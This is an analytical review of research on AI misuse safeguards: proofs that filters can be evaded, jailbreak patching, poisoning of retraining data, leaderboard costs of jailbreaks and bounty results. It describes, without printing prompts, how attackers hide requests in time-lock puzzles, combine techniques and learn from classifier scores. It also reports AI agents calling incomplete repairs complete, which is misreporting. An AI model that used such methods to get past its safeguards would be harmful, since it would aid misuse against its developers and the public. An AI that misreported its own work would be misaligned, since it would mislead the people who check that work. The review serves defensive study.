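A filter can also fail because it has less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that for some models, no efficient filter on incoming prompts can work. Their proof uses harmful prompts that are computationally indistinguishable from harmless ones, meaning that no program running within the filter's time limit can tell which group a prompt came from noticeably better than by guessing. A program with enough time could tell them apart.

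The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. In the best-known version, the setter multiplies two large secret primes to get a number *N*, picks another number *r*, and asks for the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *N*. As far as anyone knows, a solver has to do *t* squarings in a row, starting from *r*, and extra computers don't speed this up. The setter can take a shortcut because they know the primes. Ball and colleagues lock a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hide the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. They then define a model that solves the puzzle and obeys the request. A filter without the time to solve it must either let the prompt through or block innocent prompts as well.

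For this to work, the filter has to be much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues usually assume that the model takes *t* steps and the filter takes *t*^ε, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If ε is a half and the model takes a trillion steps, the proof covers filters that take up to about a million. They note that the filters in use are generally far smaller than the models they guard. But a filter that takes a tenth as many steps as its model may well fall outside the proof, because the ratio the proof requires grows as the model takes more steps.

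The proof also concerns a model that Ball and colleagues designed to fail. They reply that a filter built by an outsider who can't see inside the model has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That argument is strong against a regulator's plan to add a standard filter to any company's system, but weaker against a company that builds classifiers for its own model with full access to the weights. The paper's conclusion that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability therefore goes further than the theorem, which only rules out a filter that uses little compute and works for every model.

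They also tested 1,097 known jailbreak prompts on two filters from 2024 in a small experiment. About 34% of the prompts got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past ShieldGemma. Disguising the prompts in ways the theory suggested raised these figures to as much as 88% and 92%. Both filters are small and old, so the figures are a poor guide to current classifiers, but they suggest that the weakness isn't confined to an artificial model.

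Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter, which sees both the request and the model's answer, can be unable to tell harmful answers from harmless ones even if it runs longer than the model. Their proof defines harm in an unusual way, as the result of a process that may need far more computing than the filter. This process represents an answer's eventual effects in the world. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients.

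The impossibility proof for output filters appeared in a preprint titled *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). The work accepts that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, that the model and the measure of harm in the proof communicate through a hidden channel the filter can't detect. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a plainly written bomb recipe, but it is relevant to an attacker who receives a disguised answer and has more time to decode it than the filter had to check it. The preprint's title draws the broader conclusion that intelligence can't be separated from judgment, which is hard to support from such special cases.

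Other safeguards rewrite a suspicious prompt before the model sees it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that such a rewriter can't have three properties at once: leaving safe prompts alone, treating similar prompts similarly, and making every result safe. If a prompt changes gradually from safe to unsafe, the rewriter leaves every safe version alone. Because it treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave alone the version exactly on the boundary, which by their definition is not safe. Letting through a prompt that barely fails the test is a minor failure, but under further assumptions Bhatt and colleagues show that some clearly unsafe prompts also remain unsafe after rewriting. The theorems, which the proof assistant Lean has checked, don't cover classifiers that reject a request or send it elsewhere, as Fable 5's do when they pass requests to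 Opus 4.8.

### When the same words come from different people

Even a filter with unlimited computing power can't classify every case correctly, because the text sometimes lacks the necessary information. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants to modify a virus to escape the immune system.

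Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question and one of them is planning an attack. A filter that checks only the text has to treat them all alike. Allowing the question helps the attacker, while blocking it wrongly refuses the other 9,999 people. Users can explain why they are asking, but an attacker can type the same explanation.

Somebody who can't get a forbidden answer directly may be able to assemble it from several answers that the safeguard allows. Wybitul rightly treats this as a separate problem from jailbreaks, because the attacker hasn't bypassed anything. Patching can't solve it, since any filter setting will either block some legitimate users or let some attackers through. Much of the dispute over Fable 5 was about this problem, because you can't tell from a script that tests a repair whether its author means to defend software or attack it.

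This is a better argument for restricting access than any of the impossibility proofs, because the missing information is about the user. Wybitul proposes refusing such ambiguous requests by default and answering them for people with verified credentials. But the argument applies only to ambiguous requests. It doesn't justify withdrawing a model from people who want help with a spreadsheet, or giving up on blocking requests that are harmful no matter who makes them.

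### Whether anyone can afford the bypass

None of these results shows how much effort it takes to find a bypass. Every encrypted file has a bypass, which is its key. A common type of key has 128 bits, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. People trust encryption because decades of effort have turned up no practical shortcut, but AI safeguards have no comparable record. Jailbreakers also learn from near misses and reuse what worked on other models, rather than trying prompts at random. Researchers therefore have to measure how much effort a jailbreak takes, which could be anywhere from trivial to prohibitive.

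The proofs also don't settle whether a developer can close a particular bypass. Showing that some prompt defeats each safeguard doesn't show that a single prompt defeats every safeguard, and only the second would make patching pointless. Once a developer changes the safeguard, the old prompt may fail even if another now works, a point Vassilev makes himself.

Existence proofs can also favour the defender. Amer and colleagues prove that for any pattern of ordinary use, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output but rarely blocks a harmless one. It allows only a finite list of pre-approved harmless outputs, which covers nearly everything people receive. Nobody knows how to compile this list, and Vassilev's proof likewise doesn't show how to construct a jailbreak.

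Amer and colleagues also give a formula for the remaining danger. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause damage of at least λ when they succeed, the expected damage per use is at least α × σ × λ. A patch is meant to reduce σ and access restriction is meant mainly to reduce α, but the impossibility theorems don't give a value for either.

Vassilev told NIST that developers should search constantly for new jailbreaks, update their guardrails against each one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". His proof doesn't show that developers can reach that point. He writes that adding new rules makes the attackers' task more difficult, but he doesn't prove that each update makes the next jailbreak harder to find.

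Patching jailbreaks quickly can discourage attackers even if the next one is no harder to find than the last. Suppose a group spends $50,000 finding a universal jailbreak and then earns $5,000 a day from it. If the developer takes 30 days to patch it, the group makes a profit of $100,000. If the patch takes only five days, the group loses $25,000 and may not look for another jailbreak.

Continuous updating counts as repair if repair means blocking reported methods and perhaps some similar ones, but it can't restore confidence the way a password reset does. The work also never ends, but manufacturers revise flu vaccines every year as the virus changes, and few people would call last year's vaccine a failure for that reason.

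Vassilev's economic goal also suits some harms better than others. A fraudster will stop when jailbreaks cost more than they earn, but a government or a terrorist group may have other reasons to continue. Planning to recover quickly makes sense for a data breach but works poorly for an engineered epidemic. To prevent harm on that scale, the developer has to either make a jailbreak too expensive for the richest attacker who might want one, or keep that attacker from using the model at all.

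## How is a jailbreak patched, and does the patch hold?

Patching discourages attackers only if it is quick and stops more than the exact prompts developers have seen. The process is fairly routine. The developer learns of a jailbreak, reproduces it, judges how much it unlocks, generates similar prompts, and retrains a classifier or the model on them. The developer then checks how many harmless requests the new version blocks, releases it, and watches for new forms of the jailbreak. In experiments, retraining works well against variations on a known method. There is much less evidence about how quickly developers complete the other steps.

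### From a report to a patch

Developers hear about many jailbreaks from outside researchers. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic began taking reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But people who intend to use a jailbreak won't report it, so a developer also has to search its own traffic for jailbreaks.

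*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to check whether a suspected jailbreak works. A program separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question attached to it, then tries the jailbreak with several other harmful questions. If the model answers those too, the jailbreak works and is probably reusable. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks in the paper's tests, compared with 0.2% for the best trained detector, but it caught some new kinds of attack that the detector missed.

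The developer then has to reproduce the jailbreak. A model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so engineers have to run the jailbreak repeatedly to learn how often it works. They also have to find out which part of the system failed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers, reports that bugs in the surrounding software sometimes acted as jailbreaks. Retraining can't fix a bug like that, because even a perfect classifier can fail to block a jailbreak if the software around it is broken.

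Judging how much a jailbreak unlocks can take longer, and it was the main point of dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic has since published a draft scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily someone could find the method. A jailbreak that adds no capability scores 0 whatever its other features.

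On this scale, a jailbreak can become less serious even if nobody patches it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find it in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Staff can also raise a score above the formula's result, for instance when a jailbreak exploits an ability so fundamental that a patch will take a long time. Anthropic therefore evidently expects that some jailbreaks can't be patched quickly.

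A classifier is usually easier to retrain than the model itself. Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so, as Piet and colleagues note, its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

Sometimes retraining isn't enough. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes weaknesses that government testers found in Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic patched some of them, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the whole safeguard to address the underlying class of weakness. The announcement gives no figures for how well the new design held up, and the testers had recently built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

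Before releasing a patch, the developer has to measure false positives, the harmless requests that the patch blocks by mistake. A classifier can stop almost any jailbreak if it blocks enough requests, so a high block rate alone doesn't show that a patch is good. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% would block 10,000 of them, and a rate of 1% would block 100,000. Adjustments can continue after release, and Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier two months after launch.

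Deploying a fix is much easier for a hosted model than for most software, because one update covers every user. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of how fixes for the Linux operating system reach Android phones, found that a fix took a median of 21.5 days to reach Android's monthly versions of the Linux core and 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, although the Pixel figure is based on only eight cases.

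The technical work can also be fast. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches new jailbreaks every 24 hours. Fable 5's new classifier took more than two weeks, although Anthropic had strong reasons to hurry. Much of the delay probably comes from steps that need human judgment, such as deciding whether a report is serious and how many false positives users will tolerate.

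### Learning from a single example

By 2024, attackers had publicly broken several promising defences within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore set aside the search for an unbreakable defence and studied how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing just a few examples.

Peng and colleagues tested six known jailbreak strategies on three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight ones. A classifier checked each prompt before it reached the model. The researchers gave the defender a few successful examples of each strategy, sometimes only one. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar prompts per strategy, using the same trick to ask for different harmful things. They call this "proliferation". They then retrained the classifier on these prompts and harmless ones from real users.

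Proliferation helps because a single example contains a lot of irrelevant detail. If the only example asks about explosives, a classifier might learn to block questions about explosives without learning to recognize the trick. It is more likely to learn the trick from a thousand prompts that use it on different subjects.

With one example of each strategy, retraining the classifier reduced the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by an average of 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of altered versions, which were not in the training data, by 93.6%. An attack that used to work half the time would therefore work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% of the time in an altered form. Proliferation accounted for a good part of the reduction. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate was 12% when the researchers trained the classifier on the examples alone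 and about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated prompts.

Peng and colleagues also tried four other defences. One, which searched prompts for telltale patterns of text, worked very well against the original strategies but considerably less well against altered versions, as critics of patching would expect. The retrained classifier lost much less effectiveness. A patch can therefore generalise, but how well depends on the method the developer chooses.

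False positives barely rose, but the test may have understated the increase. The harmless prompts used in training and testing came from the same collection, so the classifier may have learned to recognize that collection. The researchers also chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker could keep probing the updated classifier until something worked. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the system responds may design attacks around it.

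The most important limitation is that a developer can respond only after a jailbreak has worked on somebody's model. A patch that arrives the next day can stop an attacker who needs weeks of help, but it comes too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate in such cases. They see some hope in attackers who first try their jailbreaks on trivial requests, such as getting the model to swear, because that could warn the developer. A careful attacker would presumably skip that step.

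### Keeping the patch up to date

Anthropic has since adopted the approach in the safeguards for its more dangerous models, and OpenAI has proposed something similar, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). Huang and colleagues also found that people who submit jailbreaks can corrupt the repair. By tampering with 1% of the training data for an open-weight classifier from Meta, the researchers could make it block nearly all harmless requests of a chosen kind, or miss up to 96% of certain jailbreaks. They didn't test Anthropic's own system, but any developer that retrains automatically on reports from strangers has reason to check those reports first.

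Even a good patch becomes outdated as attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% after nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week. After the first month, they trained it on its own predictions of which new prompts were jailbreaks, with no human labels. Weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, while blocking one in 1,000 harmless prompts. Using the detector's own predictions worked as well as having people label every prompt.

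Retraining a detector on its own guesses works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones. If the detector mistakes a new kind of jailbreak for a harmless prompt, retraining on that guess could reinforce the error. In tests reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a widely used classifier caught only 50%, 20% and 12% of three kinds of jailbreak that were new to it. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it, so their figures are more informative about jailbreaks that circulate publicly than about a skilled attacker working on one target.

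Some companies now use AI to look for new jailbreaks. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, finds weaknesses that the company can then train its next model to resist. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, the independent researcher Jasmine Cui objects that this amounts to giving a model a list of things it shouldn't do, and that no list is exhaustive. She is right about that, but Rapid Response blocked most altered attacks that weren't on any list. Her objection applies more strongly to entirely new methods of attack.

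*Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that developers who rely only on artificial, automated tests can end up with a classifier that does well on those tests and poorly elsewhere, so they still need human testers. Ordinary testing rarely exercises the patching process, because testers seldom find a jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* proposes that when one tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes many altered versions of it and gives each to a different tester. The developer can then see how well patching works when jailbreaks are common.

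### Patches against real attackers

Researchers chose the attacks in these experiments. An online game called Tensor Trust provides evidence from people trying to win. Each player protected a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model, and other players tried to make the model reply "access granted". These attacks are prompt injections, texts that get a model to set aside its instructions. They aren't quite jailbreaks, because they overcome a player's instructions rather than a developer's safeguards, but they exploit a similar weakness.

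Players could read every attack on their account and rewrite their defence. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attacks recorded from June 2023 to February 2024, grouping nearly identical texts into families to follow an attack even after someone had edited it. Owners of breached accounts returned within a week in only 27% of cases, but when they did, they changed their defence 78% of the time.

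Further attacks from the same family succeeded 52% of the time between the breach and the change, and 22% of the time after the change. Attacks can also fail more often because the attackers have become less skilled or the underlying model has changed. Chen and colleagues therefore checked how the same families did against other players over the same periods. Those attacks succeeded 25% of the time before the change and 26% after, so the attacks hadn't become weaker in general.

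These figures don't all come from the same breaches. Only 309 breaches had further attacks before the change, while 1,243 had them afterwards, and the two groups may differ, so Chen and colleagues looked at 218 breaches with attacks both before and after. The success rate against the breached player fell from 54% to 24%, while the rate against other players fell from 30% to 28%. The strictest comparison uses 203 breaches and subtracts any change among other players from the change for the breached player. The resulting fall is 24.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 to 36.

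This is good evidence that the changes helped, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Players decided whether and when to rewrite their defences, and those who did may have been more skilled or attentive in other ways. Attackers also decided whether to return, and someone whose old attack no longer worked may have tried dozens of poor variations, which would lower the success rate per attempt even if the new defence were only slightly better. Five families of attack supplied 45% of the weight in the strictest comparison. The models also date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones.

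The results also suggest that a patch works best against the attack that prompted it and gradually less well against more distant variations. When Chen and colleagues counted only exact copies of the original attack, the success rate fell by 47.4 points relative to other players. The fall was 37.8 points for very close variations, 24.5 for their main definition of a family, and 16.5 for a looser one. These figures are only a rough guide, because each comes from a somewhat different set of breaches. Amateurs had improved their defences considerably by rewriting a few sentences, but even exact copies still succeeded 36% of the time, down from 86%.

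Reading the attacks that had beaten them also led players to reuse them. Within a week, players used 10.0% of these attacks against somebody else, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they had never received. Most of this reuse came from players who were already attacking others, so the records gave working attacks to people who wanted them. Chen and colleagues suggest that companies test whether they can describe an attack without reproducing it, or hold back its full text until the victim has changed the defence. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so a developer that warns its competitors protects their users, but each warning creates another copy of the attack that can leak.

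### Why software patches also fail

Repairs to software bugs can fail, although people sometimes contrast these bugs with jailbreaks on the grounds that engineers can fix them for good. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI agents on five programs with security flaws that had no published fix. A defending agent changed the code to repair the flaw, and an attacking agent tried to defeat the repair. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted new code.

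This result doesn't prove that patching software is hopeless. Each contest ran for several rounds with the same agents and the same program, so the 117 rounds don't represent 117 separate patches, and one difficult flaw could produce a long series of defeats. A single program accounted for 49 of the rounds. The attacker also won if the repair stopped the program from working properly, even if nobody broke in. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds closely enough to determine what had happened to the patch, and they warn against counting every attacker win as a bypass.

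The attacker could also read the patch, an advantage jailbreakers usually lack. In one round, the defender stopped the original attack, and the attacker studied the new code and found a way past it. Someone attacking a hosted model has to learn about a new classifier from which requests it blocks.

Another of their results is more useful for judging a typical patch. In 92 of 524 periods (about 18%) when the original attack no longer worked and nobody was changing the code, at least one other attack succeeded. Some of these periods fell while the defender was still working, so the figure may overstate the weakness of finished patches. It also covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Three AI systems repaired between 57% and 85% of 209 publicly known flaws, but the test was only whether the known attack still worked.

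The agents also overrated their own repairs. They described 12 of their repairs to the unpublished flaws as complete, but nine of those fell short in the researchers' tests. Developers who let AI write and approve their jailbreak patches could face the same problem unless someone tests the patches separately.

Software patches can fail in the same way as jailbreak patches, by stopping the reported attack while leaving others open, so the two differ less than people usually suggest. Software companies accept partial fixes because they still make attacks harder and because the companies can release more fixes later.

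### How much a 99% block rate is worth

If a patch blocks 99% of attempts, as Fable 5's new classifier does, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table compares this with a patch that blocks 99.9%.

| Attempts | Patch stops 99% | Patch stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

If a patch blocks 99.9% of attempts instead of 99%, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts to have about the same chance of success. Both patches are weak against somebody who can try thousands of times.

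Because real attempts aren't independent, an attacker's chances can be lower or higher than the table suggests. Suppose 1% of all phrasings always get past the classifier and the other 99% never do. Somebody who sends the same prompt 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, while somebody who sends 100 unrelated phrasings has a 63.4% chance. An attacker who learns from each failure could do even better. Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores so they could see which changes were bringing them closer to success. An ordinary user sees only that the classifier blocked the request, so they have much less to learn from.

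Limiting the number of attempts can therefore matter as much as improving the patch. Suppose each blocked attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker banned. On each try, the attacker has a 1% chance of success and about a 4.95% chance of a ban, so the chance of succeeding before being banned is 1 / (1 + 4.95), or about 17%. That is far below 63.4%, with the same classifier. Attackers can get around much of this limit if they can easily open new accounts or test prompts on a copy of the classifier.

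The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. If a project requires 20 forbidden answers and each takes an average of 100 separate attempts, the attacker needs 2,000 attempts on average. With a universal jailbreak, the method that produces the first answer will probably produce the other 19. If the developer patches daily, the attacker has to get those answers before the next patch. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* points out that real attackers may get only a few answers in that time, since they spend most of their time on other parts of the project. But somebody who has prepared all the questions in advance could ask them within minutes.

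### Reports that seem to go nowhere

All of this assumes that the developer acts on reports. In several cases, researchers say it didn't.

On 25 April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle reports of security flaws, published a warning about a jailbreak called Inception. The warning, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), reports that almost the same wording worked on chatbots from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The center had notified five of the companies on 6 March. By the time of the warning, it had only one company statement to publish, from DeepSeek, which called Inception a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its model's protection. The center wrote that various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but did not name them.

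In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that a researcher had told the company about two jailbreaks that worked on Claude, one of them Inception, and that the company had marked both "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried Inception again and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. By his account, Anthropic didn't answer his messages. If this is the jailbreak in the 2025 warning, the company had known about it for more than a year and a half.

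The article gives only the researcher's side, and there could be an innocent explanation. Anthropic may have fixed the problem in one model and reintroduced it in a later one, which is a good reason to rerun old jailbreaks on every new release. It may also have given the jailbreak a low priority. The researcher's jailbreaks produced advice on uranium enrichment, as well as recipes for firebombs and methamphetamine, which people can find elsewhere. The CERT Coordination Center rated Inception, on its own, as low in severity. But a low priority would justify leaving the report open, not marking it "resolved". If the same prompts still work, the developer hasn't made even the most modest kind of repair.

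The other cases are harder to judge. *Schutzmaßnahmen durchbrochen* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that Aria Akhavan, the founder of a security company, sent Anthropic evidence from more than 700 chats in which Claude had searched software for unknown flaws, and had received no reply by the end of September. The number of chats doesn't show whether he bypassed anything important. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but it deliberately allows some searches for easier ones. Its staff would have to compare the flaws he found with those that other models can find. They may have done so and decided that there was nothing to fix, but they could still have replied to him.

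When the security company Mindgard reported a jailbreak of Claude in April 2026, it received a form letter about a ban on its account, according to *Security researchers mindgard gaslit claude forbidden information*. Mistakes like this can matter more than the quality of the classifier. If a report sits in the wrong inbox for two weeks, attackers using the same jailbreak may recover what they spent on finding it before anyone reads the report.

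These accounts don't show how long a typical repair takes, because they come from people with a complaint, and satisfied researchers rarely make the news. For Linux and Android, outsiders can work out the delay from public records of each fix. AI developers publish the share of attacks that a new classifier blocks, but they don't routinely publish when they received a report, when they released the patch, or whether the next model still blocks the old prompts.

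## Do repeated repairs make a model harder to bypass?

Even if every patch leaves some way through, repeated patching could make the next jailbreak more expensive to find, depending on how many cheap ones remain. Suppose a model has ten jailbreaks that cost $100 each to find, and all the others cost $10,000. The first nine patches seem to achieve nothing, because an attacker can still find another jailbreak for $100. The tenth raises the price to $10,000. But if the model has thousands of $100 jailbreaks, the developer could patch one every day for years without changing the price. The proofs that some bypass always exists are compatible with either case.

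Researchers have two main ways to estimate how hard a model is to bypass. Some run a fixed set of known jailbreaks against it, which shows how many of the easy ones the developer has blocked. Others let skilled people attack the model however they like, which gives a better idea of how much effort a new jailbreak takes. The two approaches can give very different results for the same model.

### The price of known methods

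FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, has put dollar figures on known jailbreak methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of the latest models from four companies in June and July 2026. A jailbreak usually combines several techniques, so the researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. They rewrote most of the public ones because developers block the exact wording of widely circulated jailbreaks but may leave the underlying weakness in place.

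These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced jailbreaker on the team put together 500 more. They tested the attacks on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each attack on a few requests and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in a domain and called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

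| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 (estimate) |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain. These attacks did best in the same places as the random ones, so the expert wasn't finding new kinds of weakness and only needed to know which techniques tend to work.

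The $58 and $278 are averages, the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply that the random search cost roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost to an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, for one particular domain, and wants to be sure it works reliably. Excluding biology, their estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the cheap first check would pay several times more. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every assumption the researchers tried, but the dollar amounts depend on who is attacking and how. The amounts also cover only model usage fees and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

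The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 is a minimum for the average cost of a successful attack, not the amount someone spent before giving up. The researchers calculated it from a limit on the success rate. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, you can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 such attacks would. The true average cost could be just above $14,200, or this kind of search might never find a successful attack. Since the figure is the same for both models, you can't use it to tell which is stronger.

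The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Even the companies with weak safeguards in other domains seem to have worked on their biology safeguards.

An AI system graded the answers. People checked a sample of its verdicts and found that it had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks, so a count of zero doesn't quite prove that every attack failed. The researchers also didn't check whether the answers were accurate. A universal jailbreak on this leaderboard gets detailed answers to forbidden questions, but those answers may add little to what an attacker can already do.

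FAR.AI used public techniques because it wanted to set a minimum standard, based on attacks that anyone could find and that some companies already block. A company that fails lacks a defence that some competitors use. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), someone could find the ingredients of some successful jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of searching online.

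Passing is much weaker evidence, which is why the announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The tests left out all attacks that adapt to a model's responses. These are the most effective attacks against well-defended models, but running them at this scale would have cost too much. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The leaderboard therefore measures robustness to known methods and simple combinations of them.

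### From one model to the next

A leaderboard compares companies at one moment, so it can't be used to tell whether repeated repair caused the differences between them. Timm and colleagues think it did, and attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Their explanation is plausible, but the companies differ in many other ways, including how much they spend.

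FAR.AI also tested three older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either, so this test is too easy to show whether Anthropic and OpenAI have improved since. On Grok 4.3, the third older model, the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology, compared with none on Grok 4.5. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Its developer seems to have repaired only the biology safeguards.

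Sometimes a new model doesn't fix a known jailbreak. Pelrine reports in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain he describes.

There is little sign that models become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them.

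The institute also timed its own experts on two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took ten minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. This is probably the best-known evidence that jailbreaking is getting harder. However, the experts broke the earlier system with a method that was already public and had to invent a new one for the later system, so part of the increase is the difference between looking up a jailbreak and devising one. We would expect such a jump from the example of the ten $100 jailbreaks, where the price rises sharply when the last $100 method stops working. The result doesn't show that jailbreaking will keep getting harder once attackers are already inventing their own methods.

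Two systems are also a very small sample, and the institute didn't name them, so they may come from different companies. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of attackers, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*. On one model, his team needed about five hours for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. His team had broken every model it had tried.

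### Results from a bounty programme

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several generations of its classifiers and published the results in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It trains these classifiers on examples that an AI system writes from a list of rules about what is permitted. The attackers had to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

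| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One check on both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Quick check, then a thorough one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

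The attackers could try any method, so these figures are relevant to new methods. Four of the jailbreaks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, but none got the newest to answer all eight.

The numbers of jailbreaks are small, though. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer systems together give firmer evidence, with eight high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest system's rate. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the classifiers guarded different models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through.

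Successful jailbreaks became rarer, but the time attackers needed to find them didn't rise steadily. By the attackers' own estimates, the four complete jailbreaks of the oldest system took an average of 27 hours, and the only complete jailbreak of its successor took 100. High-risk jailbreaks of the third system took an average of 33 hours, and the one found on the newest system took 30.

The 30 hours cover only the person who succeeded. Everyone who attacked the newest system spent about 1,736 hours in total, and an attacker planning a budget should use that figure because it includes the failed attempts. At $100 an hour, that time would cost about $174,000 for one incomplete jailbreak. A criminal who hired a single expert for a week would probably not have found one.

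The newer systems also suggest that a safeguard can become stronger without blocking more innocent people. Anthropic's original design, from early 2025, refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23% to the computing required. The newest refuses 0.05% and needs only about 3.5% as much extra computing as the oldest system in the table. Anthropic achieved this by redesigning the classifiers, partly by using signals from inside the guarded model. But when it patched Fable 5 in a hurry, false positives went up. A developer with time to rebuild a safeguard may be able to avoid much of the harm that a quick patch does to honest users.

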